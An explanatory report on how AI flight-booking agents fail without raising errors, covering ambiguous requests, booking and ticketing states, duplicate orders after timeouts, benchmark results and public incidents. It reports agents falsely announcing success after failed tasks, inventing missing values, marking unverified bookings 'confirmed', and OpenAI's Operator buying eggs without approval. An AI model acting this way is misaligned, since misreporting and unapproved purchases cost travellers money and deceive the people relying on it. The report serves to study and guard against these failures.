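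T1-Bench uses only places in the United States, which removes much of the difficulty in the Birmingham request. "Panama City" can only be the one in Florida, "Birmingham" would be in Alabama, and "San Jose" would be in California. The simulated customers are also unusually easy to understand. Winata and colleagues restrict theirs to requests that the tools can handle. Barres and colleagues explain that the instructions for airline customers are written to leave a single path to a solution. Xue and colleagues removed tasks with more than one interpretation, as did the Princeton researchers. These restrictions are reasonable because a program can't mark an answer without knowing what the customer meant, but any of them would probably exclude the Birmingham request.

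The published scores also don't break down misreadings by type, so there are no separate error rates for relative dates, time zones, children's ages or currencies. T1-Bench includes longer conversations, and every model failed every scenario that combined eight or eleven services. But those scenarios also involve far more tools and steps, so the failures don't show how often a model forgets a condition.

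CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, scores ambiguous requests separately. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80 percent of the basic tasks in all three tries, but only 46 percent of the tasks in which it had to resolve an ambiguity. Across nine models with published baseline scores, the average fell from 61 to 32 percent. The ambiguous tasks may also be harder in other ways, and controlling a car's functions is different from booking a flight. Still, a drop of that size suggests that an agent's score on clearly worded flight requests could be a poor guide to how it would handle an ambiguous one, such as "Birmingham to San Jose on 3/4".

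## What can go wrong between choosing a flight and holding a ticket?

Suppose the agent has made no mistakes so far. It has found the Birmingham traveller a return trip for two at £560 each, or £1,120 in total, and the traveller has said yes. The agent still has to confirm the offer, create the order, pay, wait for the tickets and tell the traveller the outcome. Each step produces its own success signal, and an agent can easily take one step's signal as proof that the next step has also happened.

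### A confirmed booking without a ticket

Travelport splits booking and ticketing into separate calls. According to its *Flights Booking Guide*, the agent puts the travellers and the offer into a "workbench", a session that lasts 30 minutes, and then commits it. If the commit succeeds, the airline has confirmed the seats and the agent has a six-character reference, but no ticket exists yet. The booking usually expires if nobody issues a ticket within about 24 hours.

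By default, Travelport completes a booking even if the price has changed since the agent added the offer. Its sample warning shows an increase from 725 to 740 pounds. For flights sold through Travelport's traditional channel, a developer can ask to see this warning before the booking is made. Otherwise, the warning arrives with the confirmation. By default, Travelport handles schedule changes and connections that the airline considers too short in the same way. An agent that reads only the booking reference in the reply would miss these warnings.

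Payment is usually a separate step from booking. An agent can store a card with some bookings, but this doesn't charge the card. In the standard process in Travelport's *Ticketing Guide*, tickets are issued only after the agent sends a payment and commits a second time. Each traveller then gets a 13-digit ticket number. A few airlines don't use tickets, and the first commit completes the purchase. An agent that always requires a ticket number would wrongly report a problem with those bookings.

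An approved card doesn't guarantee a ticket, because the airline can reject the ticket request or fail to answer it. A sample alert from Travelport shows a credit card approval code a few lines below the words "electronic ticketing transaction cancelled".

Some error messages are misleading. Duffel warns that airlines have different rules on passenger types such as "child", and that some report no availability when the types in the order don't match those in the search. The agent then receives an error that the offer is no longer available, and may tell a family that their flight has sold out when it still has seats. Duffel recommends searching with each passenger's age rather than a passenger type.

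### What state is the order in?

The table shows the main states of an order. Most come from AirGateway's *BookingPad Orders*, a guide to the statuses in one booking tool. The first state comes from Travelsoft's *OrderRetrieve operation*, which requires the agent to keep retrieving the order until the status changes.

| State | What has happened | What an agent might wrongly report |
|---|---|---|
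| On request | The seller has yet to confirm that seats are available | "Your seats are reserved" |
| On hold | A reservation exists, but nobody has paid | "Your trip is booked" |
| Issuing | The card payment has gone through, and the system is trying to issue tickets | "You have your tickets" |
| Ticketed | The tickets exist | Nothing, if they are for the right trip |
| Expired | The deadline passed without a ticket, and the reservation has probably gone | "We're still holding your seats" |
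| Voided or cancelled | The traveller can no longer use the booking | "You're all set", repeated from an earlier message |

A booking's status alone often doesn't show whether a ticket has been issued. Travelport's sample reply for a held booking gives its status as "Confirmed". Booking.com's *Flight order details* lists three statuses, `booked`, `cancelled` and `unknown`, none of which distinguishes a reservation from a ticket.

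Duffel's `awaiting_payment` field is true while the airline holds unpaid seats. According to Duffel's *Holding Orders and Paying Later*, it becomes false either when the customer pays or when the customer misses the deadline and the airline releases the seats. An agent that holds the San Jose flights on Monday and finds `awaiting_payment: false` on Friday could report either a paid trip or no trip. To find out which is correct, it has to check the order for ticket documents.

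The price of a held order can change unless the airline has guaranteed it. Duffel doesn't notify customers of schedule changes to a held order until they have paid, but trying to pay for a changed itinerary produces an error.

Booking software can record the wrong state too. TST LLC's *Hotfix* (2026), the release notes for a booking platform, lists two faults of this kind in bookings made through Sabre. In one, the log recorded that ticketing had failed when it had succeeded. In the other, the platform marked the whole booking as failed because the ticketing step had failed. The company now puts those bookings on hold instead. An agent that relied on either record might try to buy the trip again.

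### How one trip becomes two bookings

A more common reason to try again is that no reply arrives. In this example, the agent's software waits 30 seconds for an answer:

| Time | What happens | Total charged |
|---|---|---|
| 20:00:00 | The agent sends an order for two people at £1,120 | £0 |
| 20:00:30 | The agent stops waiting and assumes that the order failed | £0 |
| 20:00:35 | It searches again and finds the same flights at the same price | £0 |
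| 20:01:05 | It sends a second order | £0 |
| 20:01:15 | The airline completes the first order, but the agent is no longer listening | £1,120 |
| 20:01:30 | The airline completes the second order and the agent receives a reference | £2,240 |
| 20:01:35 | The agent writes, "Your trip is booked for £1,120" | £2,240 |

The agent's message matches its records, which show only one booking. Its mistake was to treat the lack of a response as a failed booking. Duffel says that airlines can take up to 120 seconds to respond and that developers must wait at least 130. Expedia Group's *Handling booking requests*, which covers hotels and cars as well as flights, reports that 98 percent of bookings can finish within 30 seconds. At that rate, an agent with a 30-second limit would give up on about 20 of every 1,000 bookings while they were still in progress.

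Duffel blocks some duplicate bookings. It refuses a second order for an offer that the agent has already tried to book, but this check would not apply in the example because the agent searched again and had a new offer. Duffel also has an error for a booking whose details match an existing one. The standard message for that error ends "please select another offer", and an agent that followed this instruction would buy the traveller a second trip on a different flight.

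Waiting longer doesn't solve the whole problem, because the connection between the service and the airline can time out as well. Duffel's *We've added a new error code* explains that this can leave an order in the airline's system that Duffel doesn't know about. Duffel's replies to an order request therefore cover several degrees of certainty:

| Reply | Does a booking exist? |
|---|---|
| 201 | Yes, and the agent receives the order |
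| 200 | Yes, but the order may take a couple of hours to appear in Duffel's system |
| 202 | Not yet known |
| 500 | Possibly, so the agent should not retry |
| 502 with `order_not_created` | No, and Duffel guarantees that nobody has taken payment |
| 503 | No, and the agent can try again later |

The 200 and 202 replies occur only with card payments. An agent that receives a 200 and then looks for the order may find nothing for an hour or more, conclude that the booking failed and start again. A booking can also exist after a 500. Duffel's *We've fixed creating orders involving American Airlines and United's "regional carriers"* describes a fault, since repaired, in which the service often made the booking but returned a 500.

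When Duffel returns a 202 response, it sends the outcome later to an address on the developer's server. A chat agent that acts only when the traveller writes won't pass the outcome on unless the developer has connected that address to the agent.

Travelport's status codes can mislead in the other direction, by indicating success when a request has failed. According to Travelport's *Error Messaging*, when the system can't reach a supplier, it replies with the message "COMMUNICATION ERROR" and the status code 200. "PAYMENT DATA IS INVALID" also comes with a 200. A language model that reads the whole reply should notice the message, but ordinary code that checks only the number would treat both replies as successes.

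### Idempotency keys

The usual protection against duplicates is an idempotency key, a unique label that the buyer's software attaches to a purchase. If the server receives the same label again, it doesn't create a second order. In its *Idempotency* documentation, the general purchasing service Zinc promises at most one order per key. In the timeline above, the second request would have carried the first one's key, and the traveller would have paid £1,120.

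Among flight services, Expedia Group has the clearest procedure for retrying a booking without duplicating it. The developer creates an `affiliate_reference_id` for each booking and uses it for every attempt. If no answer comes within 90 seconds, the agent looks up the booking by that ID. A "not found" error at this point means the booking either failed or is still in progress, so the agent sends the order again with the same ID. If the first attempt is still running, Expedia replies that an itinerary with this ID already exists, and the agent goes back to checking for up to 30 minutes. If the agent used a new ID after the "not found" error, it could book the flight twice.

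Duffel's guidance on order replies mentions no idempotency key. However, Duffel refuses to book the same offer twice, which provides some of the same protection, and an agent can search existing orders by offer. The headers in Travelport's *Workbench Commit* include an identifier for tracing related calls but no idempotency key. Sabre's advice was the riskiest. In April 2024, Sabre's *Errors* described a timeout during order creation as a temporary internal error and gave the remedy as "Retry your request", without telling the developer to check for an existing order first.

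Other booking systems treat idempotency keys as standard. Prioticket, a ticketing service outside aviation, supports them because a booking may exist even after a timeout or a 500 error (*Timeout Handling*). Google requires its partners to handle repeated requests safely because it may resend a booking request when it receives no response (*CreateBooking Ready*).

A key works only if every attempt at the same purchase uses it. A language model could easily invent a new one for the second attempt, so ordinary code should create the key when the traveller approves the purchase, and store it. The key also works only with the server that recognises it. If the agent gives up on one seller and buys from another, the second seller has no record of the first order, so the key can't prevent a duplicate purchase.

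### What models do with an unclear reply

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 open-weight models handle uncertainty about whether a change went through. Twelve of its tasks required making a change in a simulated system, such as a booking or a refund. The first attempt returned an ambiguous status, and the change had gone through in half of the runs.

When the reply was ambiguous but the change had gone through, the models completed 67 of 180 runs, almost the same as the 70 of 180 they completed with a clear reply. When the reply was ambiguous and the change had not gone through, they completed only 14 of 180. In 235 of the 310 runs in which a model encountered the ambiguous reply, it neither successfully checked the result nor successfully tried again.

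This suggests the models mostly carried on as though the change had worked. With a flight, that would leave the traveller with no booking more often than with two. But the code that sends the model's calls may also repeat a request automatically after a timeout, without reporting the retry to the model. The tested models were a mixed group, and three completed none of the benchmark's 24 tasks even under normal conditions, so the strongest commercial models may do much better.

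### When only half the trip is booked

A return trip sold as one offer is normally booked in full or not at all, but with two one-way tickets, one purchase can succeed and the other fail. Suppose the agent finds outbound flights at £290 each with one airline and return flights at £270 each with another, so the total for two travellers is still £1,120. It buys the outbound flights for £580, but by then the £270 return fare has sold out and the next cheapest is £370. Completing the trip would bring the total to £1,320, which is £120 over their combined limit.

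Duffel says some orders can be cancelled for a full refund, typically within 24 hours of payment, though orders made within a week of departure may not qualify. After that, the fare's conditions apply. Duffel's sample order has a £100 penalty for a refund before departure. With the same penalty on this order, the traveller would get back £480. On a non-refundable fare, they could lose the full £580.

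The agent can reduce the risk by putting both flights in one reservation. Travelport allows this for two one-way offers from its traditional channel, but not for New Distribution Capability offers. If both airlines allow holds, the agent can also hold both flights and pay only after it has secured both.

An agent can also make mistakes when cancelling a booking. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a test on a simulated airline in which a customer wanted to cancel a Philadelphia–LaGuardia booking only if it was refundable. It wasn't, because it was an uninsured economy booking more than 24 hours old. The agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model, treated the booking as still within the 24-hour window. The customer agreed to cancel, believing a full refund was available, and the agent cancelled the trip. Duffel's orders include the exact time the free cancellation period ends, so code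 can check this without relying on the model.

The same period would rescue the traveller who paid £2,240, but only if somebody notices the second booking within a day.

### Agents that report success anyway

The traveller usually learns the outcome from the agent's last message. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined how often that message is wrong, using 9,876 conversations between simulated customers and agents from eight model families in τ²-bench, the customer-service test with the simulated airline. The agents failed 393 of the 1,797 airline conversations. The final message claimed success in 45 percent of those failures, admitted a problem or handed over in 38 percent, and was unclear in the rest. About one airline conversation in ten therefore ended with a false claim of success.

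The share of failures that included a false claim was similar in the retail part, at 47 percent, but only 3 percent in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani thinks this checking may discourage false claims, but warns that one such setting can't prove it. The share also varied widely by model, from 13 percent to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model.

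Advani sorted the messages by phrases such as "successfully" and "all set", and a manual check of 200 messages matched this sorting 91.5 percent of the time. Some of these claims may have been true even though the agent failed the task. For example, an agent might change a booking to the wrong flight and accurately report that it changed the booking.

In some failures described in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), the simulated customer approved a booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never had a turn to make the booking. One of these customers was a widower whose $771 booking never went through. These cases probably don't inflate the 45 percent much, because the agent's last message would have been a request for approval, which Advani counts as honest.

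How a tool reports its failure strongly affects whether a model invents the missing value. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), models with a typical deployment prompt never invented a value when the tool reported a timeout or a server error. When the tool reported success but withheld the value for lack of permission, they invented one 45.3 percent of the time. The rate was 18.6 percent for expired data and 8.1 percent for an empty result. An order reply with a success code but no ticket number is misleading in the same way.

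An agent's instructions also affect whether it reports a failure. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested six models after a tool failure and found false claims of success in 22.8 percent of replies, most of them in response to particular prompts. In the first three models tested, the rate was 85.0 percent when the prompt forced a choice of answer, and close to zero when it was neutral or merely urgent. A booking app that accepts only "booked" or "not booked" might create the same pressure, since the agent has no way to report that the outcome is unknown.

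Agents can make false reports out of old habit, even when they are under no pressure. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents that had outdated experience of a tool but complete documentation for the current version. Of 348 failed runs, 347 ended with a message that the task was done. In one group of runs, agents that first used the tool the old way succeeded in 94 of the 97 cases where they looked at the record afterwards, and in 1 of the 184 where they didn't.

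A false report can also spread to other systems. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent booking flights through a website clicked a button and announced success without looking at the resulting page. Still without verifying the booking, it then created two events in the user's real Google Calendar, with flight numbers, a reservation number and the status "confirmed".

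## What has gone wrong with travel and purchasing agents in practice?

Most of the failures described so far come from experiments, documentation and worked examples. There are fewer public accounts of real losses, and those that have drawn the most attention in travel involve an airline's own system. American Airlines uses a program called AURA, short for "AUtomated ReAccommodation", to rebook passengers after delays and cancellations. It predicts which travellers will miss a connection and moves them to a later flight in advance, without any request from them. If the prediction is wrong, the traveller holds a valid reservation for a flight they didn't choose, and the airline's system registers no error.

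### American Airlines' automatic rebooking

*Airline's AI rebooks passengers without asking* (Gatemand, 2026) reports that AURA was moving passengers off flights they could still catch, with no employee reviewing the decision. A note under this September article discloses that Gatemand is an AI bot. The article describes two cases from August. The consumer journalist Elliott (2026) gives a better account of them in *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?*

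Marc Thiessen, a Washington Post columnist, complained on X after American changed his itinerary while he was travelling through Chicago. A day later the media consultant Beverly Hallberg replied that the same thing had happened to her. She had spent part of a long wait on the tarmac phoning the airline to restore her original booking. Elliott explains that both passengers' connecting flights were also delayed, which gave them more time than the software had allowed for.

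The accounts disagree about what happened next. *Automated rebooking without consent*, a summary of a blog report, states that both passengers reached the gate on time and staff turned them away. Elliott writes that nobody was turned away, that Thiessen kept flying, and that Hallberg got her seat back with a phone call. Hallberg's own words support Elliott. Gatemand quotes her as saying she "had to call and switch my connecting flight back to the original itinerary", in the same article that claims passengers had no way back onto their flights. The documented harm to Hallberg is that phone call, and it is unclear whether the change did more than annoy Thiessen.

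An earlier passenger lost most of a day. In May 2025 the travel blogger Gary Leff published the account of a reader flying from Traverse City, Michigan, to Dallas by way of Chicago, in View from the Wing's *American Airlines Gives Away Your Seat If They Think You’ll Be Late*. The events ran as follows:

1. At the gate in Traverse City, the passenger received an email saying that American had rebooked them "due to a delay". The airline's app still showed the flight as on time.
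2. The flight left and landed on time.
3. The passenger reached the original connecting gate in Chicago 20 minutes before boarding began. Staff told them that the flight was full and they had no seat.
4. American sent them to Dallas through Moline, Illinois, with arrival at 5:45 pm instead of 11 am.
5. The airline refused compensation because the rebooking had resulted from a "delay".

An anonymous commenter on the blog looked up the first flight and reported that an estimated arrival delay of about an hour had appeared roughly an hour before departure, with no change to the departure time. If that is right, AURA acted on a forecast that soon turned out to be wrong, and nothing reversed the rebooking when the forecast changed. An agent makes a similar mistake when it quotes a morning fare in the evening. American didn't confirm the commenter's explanation. Its spokesperson told Leff only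 that somebody would contact the customer.

The case that sounds most serious has the weakest link to AURA. *American Airlines AI Gave Away Their Seats* (Leff, 2026) describes passengers in Miami who missed a wedding after a gate agent refused to let them board a flight to Boston, telling them it was closed while other people were still boarding. The story came from a Reuters White House correspondent on social media. The headline blames AI, but in the text Leff calls this "the most likely explanation" and has to assume that the passengers came off a delayed connecting flight. They could also have lost their seats because the flight was oversold or an employee made a mistake.

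Readers' comments on the same post show how easily people can blame AURA for any lost seat. One commenter blames AURA but admits reaching the gate ten minutes before departure, after the airline's 15-minute deadline. Another recalls American bumping them twice in Dallas about 20 years ago, long before AURA existed.

### Why the mistake is hard to see

AURA looks for passengers who are "certain to misconnect" and gives their seats to other people who need them, according to an internal memo that Leff quotes. The airline calls these seats "discovered inventory". The flight may appear slightly overbooked for a while. According to the memo, staff will no longer see in the general flight information that automatic rebooking has run, but they can identify an affected passenger by the words "PRNG Update" in the individual reservation.

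Suppose the Birmingham travellers change planes in Dallas on the way to San Jose, and AURA wrongly moves them from their original flight to two confirmed seats on the evening flight. A gate agent who checks either flight finds consistent records, and so does a booking agent that checks only whether the order is confirmed. To find the mistake, somebody has to know that the travellers are standing at the gate for their original flight. Leff also connects AURA with American's plan to staff gates with one employee instead of two, which leaves fewer people to notice.

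American Airlines' messages can present a forecast as a fact. Its *Delayed or canceled flights* page promises a new flight if "a delay causes you to miss your connection", which describes rebooking after the connection is missed. In One Mile at a Time's *My Avoidable American Airlines Missed Connection*, a passenger flying to Dallas receives an email before landing that says they have already missed their connection there. American had rebooked them for the next morning, in economy instead of business class. The post may describe a system older than AURA. Still, an automated assistant that read such an email would have no reason to check whether the traveller could make the original flight.

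Some passengers can object before they are rebooked. A frequent flyer who commented on Leff's post said they always got a prompt before a rebooking when they were on the plane's wifi. They also said they used the app's chat to tell staff that they could still make their connecting flight. A passenger without wifi would miss the prompt.

Gatemand also confuses AURA with Connect Assist, another American Airlines program, and reports that the airline extended the "combined system" to six hubs in 2026. Connect Assist appears to do nearly the opposite of automatic rebooking. It identifies flights that can wait briefly for late passengers and texts those passengers how long they have to reach the gate, according to the Daily Tribune (2025). Fox News lists Chicago, Miami, Philadelphia and Phoenix among the airports where American has introduced it. The 2026 expansion is therefore poor evidence that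 automatic rebooking has spread.

American's main defence, Elliott reports, is that its technology now gets customers to their destinations with 25 percent less delay, on average, than in 2023. Even if AURA produced all of that improvement, it could still be making serious mistakes. Suppose AURA rebooks 100 passengers. Ninety would have missed their connections, and early rebooking saves each of them three hours. The other ten would have made their connections, and rebooking makes each of them arrive six hours later. The group saves 270 hours and loses 60, so the average delay still falls by 2.1 hours.

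Leff criticizes the airline, but he also thinks that AURA works well most of the time and that complaints have become less frequent. His impression comes from the emails readers happen to send, but it is more believable because it goes against his own argument.

### The eggs that nobody asked Operator to buy

The clearest case of an agent spending a user's money without permission is a purchase of eggs in February 2025. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's browser agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator ordered a dozen through the delivery service Instacart for about $31, including fees and a tip. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for the user's approval before making a purchase, and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

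The order looked normal to the shop because the eggs existed, the payment was valid and the address was correct. The only sign of a mistake was that Fowler had asked for a search, not a purchase, and the shop never saw that request. An agent asked to "find us the cheapest flight to San Jose" could make the same error, with a bill of £1,120 instead of $31.

This is strong evidence that the failure happened, because the user described it under his own name, the charge is specific, and the company accepted the account. But a single order by a journalist trying out a new product is weak evidence of how often it happened. The failure also didn't go unnoticed for long, since a charge and a delivery are hard to miss.

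AURA and Operator both acted without consent, but only Operator malfunctioned by doing so, because OpenAI intended it to ask before buying. American built AURA to rebook passengers before they ask for help, so a passenger who objects to not being asked is objecting to the design, and AURA malfunctions only when its predictions are wrong.

### United's ban on outside agents

On 11 November 2026 United Airlines announced that it would restrict AI agents that act for its customers. *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) covers "unauthorized, third-party personal AI agents or assistants", both on United's website and app and through travel agencies and aggregators. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) gives Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots as examples of agents that consumers are starting to use. Because the restriction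 applies to "unauthorized" agents, United could still approve some later.

United also changed its contract of carriage that day and reserved the right to cancel any reservation that breaks the new rule, according to *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026). The restrictions cover changing and servicing tickets as well as buying them.

United Airlines gives three reasons:

| Stated reason | Would it still apply if agents never made a mistake? | What would address it |
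|---|---|---|
| Customers who share passwords may expose sensitive information | Yes | A way for agents to act without the customer's password |
| Agents may make unintended purchases, change accounts or spend miles | No | Better agents, or a check before each action |
| Agents may break federal rules, for example at check-in | Yes | Leaving the declaration to the passenger |

The security argument applies however well the agent understands its user. If an agent stores a customer's password and a criminal steals it, the customer is at risk even if the agent has booked every flight correctly. *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bank of America had also told customers the week before never to give agents their user IDs and passwords.

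The concern about unintended purchases is closer to the failures in flight booking, but United offers no evidence for it. Its statement says only that agents' actions "may result in" such purchases, without describing any customer, booking or sum of money. United may well have seen cases, since it handles the complaints.

Federal rules require passengers to confirm at check-in that their bags contain no banned substances such as explosives, and United argues that a human must do this. The rule doesn't by itself explain a ban on booking by automated agents, because an agent could book a flight and leave the check-in to the traveller.

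United also has a commercial reason to restrict agents. Cross reports that its chief executive, Scott Kirby, has said the airline wants to avoid a new intermediary between itself and its customers. Airlines have dealt with intermediaries for decades, and an assistant that compares every carrier could weaken United's hold on people who now open its app first. The security argument could still be right, but United would have this motive even if agents were safe.

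Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs the identity-verification company Trua, told Smalley that blocking agents "just delays the inevitable". He wants wider use of verified identity tokens, digital credentials that could show whom an agent is acting for. Trua stands to benefit from that, but tokens could reduce the need to share passwords. They wouldn't prevent a wrong purchase, such as an agent buying the Birmingham travellers tickets from Alabama.

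The ban could create a new kind of silent failure. If United's website blocks an agent with a clear message, the agent can report that it couldn't book. But an agent that books through an aggregator may get a valid reference and lose the reservation days later, when United discovers how the customer bought it. Unless the agent checks the order again or receives the cancellation notice, it won't correct its report that the trip is booked.

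United's statement doesn't explain how the airline will recognise such bookings. The search requests that sellers send to Amadeus or Duffel contain airports, dates and passengers, but not whether a person or a program chose them. United may have to rely on travel agencies to keep automated agents out, or look for unusual patterns in searches and bookings.

### Which failures have public cases?

The incidents fall unevenly across the ways in which an agent can fail:

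| Mechanism | Best public evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expired data | The Traverse City rebooking | The outdated delay forecast is a commenter's explanation |
| Malformed query | Tests of live services by Li and colleagues | No traveller or booking |
| Misread request | Edward Gamson's trip to Grenada instead of Granada | A human clerk took the booking |
| Failed commitment | Faults that Duffel and TST have described in their own notices | No named travellers and no count of bookings |
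| Action without consent | Operator's egg order, and the rebookings of Thiessen and Hallberg | No count of similar cases |

Some cases fit two rows of the table. Operator misread a request to find eggs as a request to buy them, then skipped the approval step that should have exposed the mistake. The Traverse City passenger also never agreed to the new flight. The table lists each case under the failure that caused most of the harm.

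Action without consent is the best-documented failure, probably because it leaves a visible result, such as Fowler's charge or Thiessen's changed itinerary. A malformed query leaves only a list of ordinary flights. If a service ignores the non-stop filter, the traveller may conclude that every flight has a stop, book one and never complain. The number of public cases depends heavily on how visible each failure is, so the empty rows are weak evidence that those failures are rare.

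Failed commitments are a partial exception because they have left records in technical notices, though not in news stories. These notices are good evidence that such faults occur in working systems, since companies have little reason to report bugs that don't exist. But the notices don't show whether any automated agent responded to a fault by buying a second trip.

None of the incidents in the table is a documented case of an AI agent booking a real traveller on the wrong date, to the wrong city or under the wrong name. Two better-known stories aren't examples either. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerned a chatbot's wrong advice about a refund, and the agent that searched Etihad's website is notable for how much it searched. Wrong bookings of this kind may have occurred without any published account that connects them to an agent.

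### Why the incidents can't give a failure rate

A silent failure usually becomes public only if the traveller notices it, connects it to the agent and tells someone, and a journalist or blogger then finds it interesting. Travellers often don't report the failure. One who sees the wrong date within a day may cancel for a full refund and forget about it, while another may assume they typed the date wrong. The agent's own records may list both bookings as successful.

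United's new rule could also discourage reports, because a customer who tells the airline that an agent booked the wrong date may be admitting to a booking that United can cancel. But United promises to publish advice on where to get help after an unintended action. If customers use it, the airline will collect the kind of records that are now missing, though it may not share them.

The people in the published cases also had unusual access to an audience. Thiessen and Fowler write for a national newspaper, Hallberg works in media, and a White House correspondent publicised the Miami story. The Traverse City passenger seems to be the exception, but that case became public because a well-known blogger took it up. A traveller who loses seven hours and has no audience will more often end up with a complaint number than a published account.

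Retelling then makes uncertain causes look certain and a few incidents look like many. Leff wrote that AURA's involvement was what "appears to have happened" in the Traverse City case. Within days, Aviation A2Z (2025) repeated the story and stated as fact that AURA was the cause. Several articles describe the August rebookings with different endings, so anyone counting articles would count the same passengers more than once.

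Even a perfect list of public cases wouldn't give a rate. If $N$ is the number of bookings, $f$ the share that go wrong, and $r$ the chance that a wrong booking leads to a public report, the expected number of reports is

$$R = N \times f \times r$$

Only $R$ is visible. Suppose that five wrong bookings by agents have become public. The failure rate $f$ then depends entirely on two numbers that nobody outside the companies knows:

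| Bookings made by agents | Wrong bookings that become public | Wrong bookings in total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 50 | 0.05% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.05% |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 | 50 | 0.0005% |

The same five reports fit a failure rate of one in 20 or one in 200,000.

The share of AURA's rebookings that were unnecessary is hard to estimate. The denominator should include only the passengers AURA moved, a much smaller number than the roughly 132 million American carried on scheduled flights in the year to August 2026 (Bureau of Transportation Statistics, 2026). Counting the unnecessary rebookings is even harder, because most people who receive a rebooking notice probably go to the new gate and so never find out whether they could have caught the first flight.

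American could estimate the number from data it should already have. For each passenger AURA moved, it could compare the time the first plane reached its gate with the time the connecting flight stopped boarding, and allow for the walk between gates. Moving a passenger who had enough time would count as a possible mistake. Some of these passengers would still have missed the flight, for example because they walked slowly or waited for a bag, so the result would be an upper estimate.

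A company that runs a booking agent can count its completed orders, but it can't tell from those orders alone how many were wrong. To estimate the error rate, it would have to take a random sample of orders, including trips that nobody complained about, and compare each ticket with what the traveller originally asked for.

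## Which safeguards catch a failure that raises no error?

A company can review a sample of past orders to estimate how often its agent books the wrong trip, but this comes too late to help the travellers in the sample. To stop a wrong booking, the system has to compare what the agent is about to do with what the traveller asked for. One check isn't enough, because the information to check becomes available at different stages. Before the search, the agent has only the traveller's words and account. The search adds the seller's offers, and a ticket number exists only at the end.

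### Settling the values before the search

For each slot, the agent can store a value with only one reading, together with where that value came from:

| Phrase | Stored value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| "Two of us" | 2 adults | Guess |
| "Birmingham" | BHX, England | Home address in the account |
| "San Jose" | SJC, California | Guess |
| "3/4" | Saturday 3 April 2027 | British date order |
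| "back the Sunday after" | Leaving Sunday 11 April 2027 | Guess |
| "under 600" | Less than £600 each | Guess |

Ordinary code can do much of the work of detecting ambiguous requests. It can fetch every airport that matches "Birmingham" instead of taking the first, and add the weekday to each date. It can also list the remaining interpretations of the request and check whether they lead to different queries. For example, a budget of "600" could mean 600 each or 600 in total, but these are the same limit for someone travelling alone, so the agent only needs to ask when there is more than one traveller.

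Asking about each guess separately would annoy most travellers, but one message can cover them all: "Birmingham, England, to San Jose, California, leaving Saturday 3 April and flying back Sunday 11 April, two adults, up to £600 each. Is that right?" The check fails when the agent doesn't treat a wrong value as a guess. For example, if the account wrongly lists an American address, the code will choose Birmingham, Alabama, without asking.

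*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes a rule for when to ask: only when the agent expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its use of tools. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of reading $i$. An agent that is 98 percent sure the origin is Birmingham, England, has 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the origin. If it is 70 percent sure the destination is San Jose, California, it has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the destination, so asking about San Jose would remove more uncertainty.

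But a small uncertainty can be expensive. A 2 percent chance of wasting £1,120 on tickets from Alabama is an expected loss of £22.40, which easily justifies a question that takes five seconds to answer. Because searching again is quick, an agent can reasonably guess for a search as long as it confirms the guess before paying.

The method was designed for a harder case than most booking software handles, but in its example the agent asks its question after a tool call fails because information is missing. A search from BHM doesn't fail, so an agent that waits for an error before asking would never ask about Birmingham.

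### Do models ask or guess?

Models often recognise an ambiguous question and answer it anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models identified 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge ambiguity, but models typically answered more than 95 percent of the time when simply given the questions. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but did so on only about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions.

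Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even fewer questions. A list of flights might have the same effect on a booking agent, since 14 plausible offers make the request look clear. However, the models were old (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest), and the prompt told them to answer, which probably discouraged questions.

Agents that use tools do better, but not reliably. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated systems. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail, and the agent should refuse or ask. The agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

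The table gives the percentage of pairs passed in the three categories closest to a badly worded flight request.

| Model | Missing detail | Ambiguous action | Conflicting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 33.3 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3 | 50.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 33.3 | 40.6 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1 | 53.3 | 25.1 |
| Average of all 17 | 51 | 39 | 33 |

Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model tried every task once, so small differences mean little. The models are also older than the best ones on sale in December 2026. The more useful finding is that being good at the tasks didn't make the models good at holding back. On average, they passed 80.6 percent of the tasks where they should act and 59.1 percent of those where they shouldn't.

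The models were also no more careful when a task involved changing something. They refused or asked in 63.0 percent of those tasks, and in 62.0 percent of tasks that only required a report. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

Telling an agent to ask more often has its own drawback. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) uses a simulated user to compare several strategies, including a question-heavy one labeled "Clrf" and a more selective one labeled "DisPO". The table gives the results on a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions.

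| Strategy | Accuracy (%) | Length of conversation | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| DisPO | 64.7 | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
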